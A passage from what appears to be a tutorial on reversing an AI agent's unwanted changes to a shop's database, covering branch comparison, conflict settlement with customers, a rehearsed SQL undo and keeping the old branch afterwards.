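WHERE p.credit IS DISTINCT FROM n.credit;
```

It returns customers 7, 8 and 9, but the stream shows that the agent changed only 7 and 8. Similar queries on the other tables return three orders, the refund and the shipment.

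Comparing the two branches also checks the stream for errors. If a row differs between them but has no change event, the stream has a gap, perhaps because of a cascade or a truncated table. If a before-image doesn't match the old branch, someone may have changed the row between the branch point and the agent's write, or the event may be wrong.

**4. Settle the conflicts.** Suppose the clerk confirms that the 20 was a bonus. Customer 7 still wants order 501 and agrees to pay back the 60 on delivery. Customer 8 is happy to keep order 504, which is already on its way, and doesn't need order 502. The undo then has only three statements:

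```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'open'
  WHERE id = 501 AND status = 'cancelled';
UPDATE customers SET credit = 40 WHERE id = 8 AND credit = 90;
UPDATE customers SET credit = 120 WHERE id = 7 AND credit = 20;
```

The refund stays on record, and the shop adds a row when the customer pays. The undo reverses four of the agent's six changes. The two changes in T2, which replaced order 502 with order 504, stay because customer 8 agreed to them.

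**5. The shop rehearses the undo** by running the complete file on the rehearsal branch, including the row-count checks and the label `undo_s42`. This shows whether a trigger changes the results, a foreign key blocks a statement or a column has been renamed since. It also shows roughly how long the undo will hold its locks. If an attempt fails, the shop can discard the branch and try again on a new one.

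**6. Applying it to the real database.** The operator runs the same file in one transaction and repeats the checks before committing. Clerks may have made changes since the rehearsal, so the conditions in the `WHERE` clauses are still needed. If one of them fails, the operator rolls back, creates a fresh rehearsal branch and examines the new conflict. The paused programs should restart only after the undo has committed and someone has checked how they will treat the repaired rows. For example, the refund job must not issue a second refund if customer 7 cancels order 501 before paying back the first.

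**7. The shop should keep the old branch for a while.** Another customer may report a problem next week, and `before-s42` still has the original values. The shop should delete the branch once the accounts are reconciled, because Neon uses storage to keep the history that the branch depends on.
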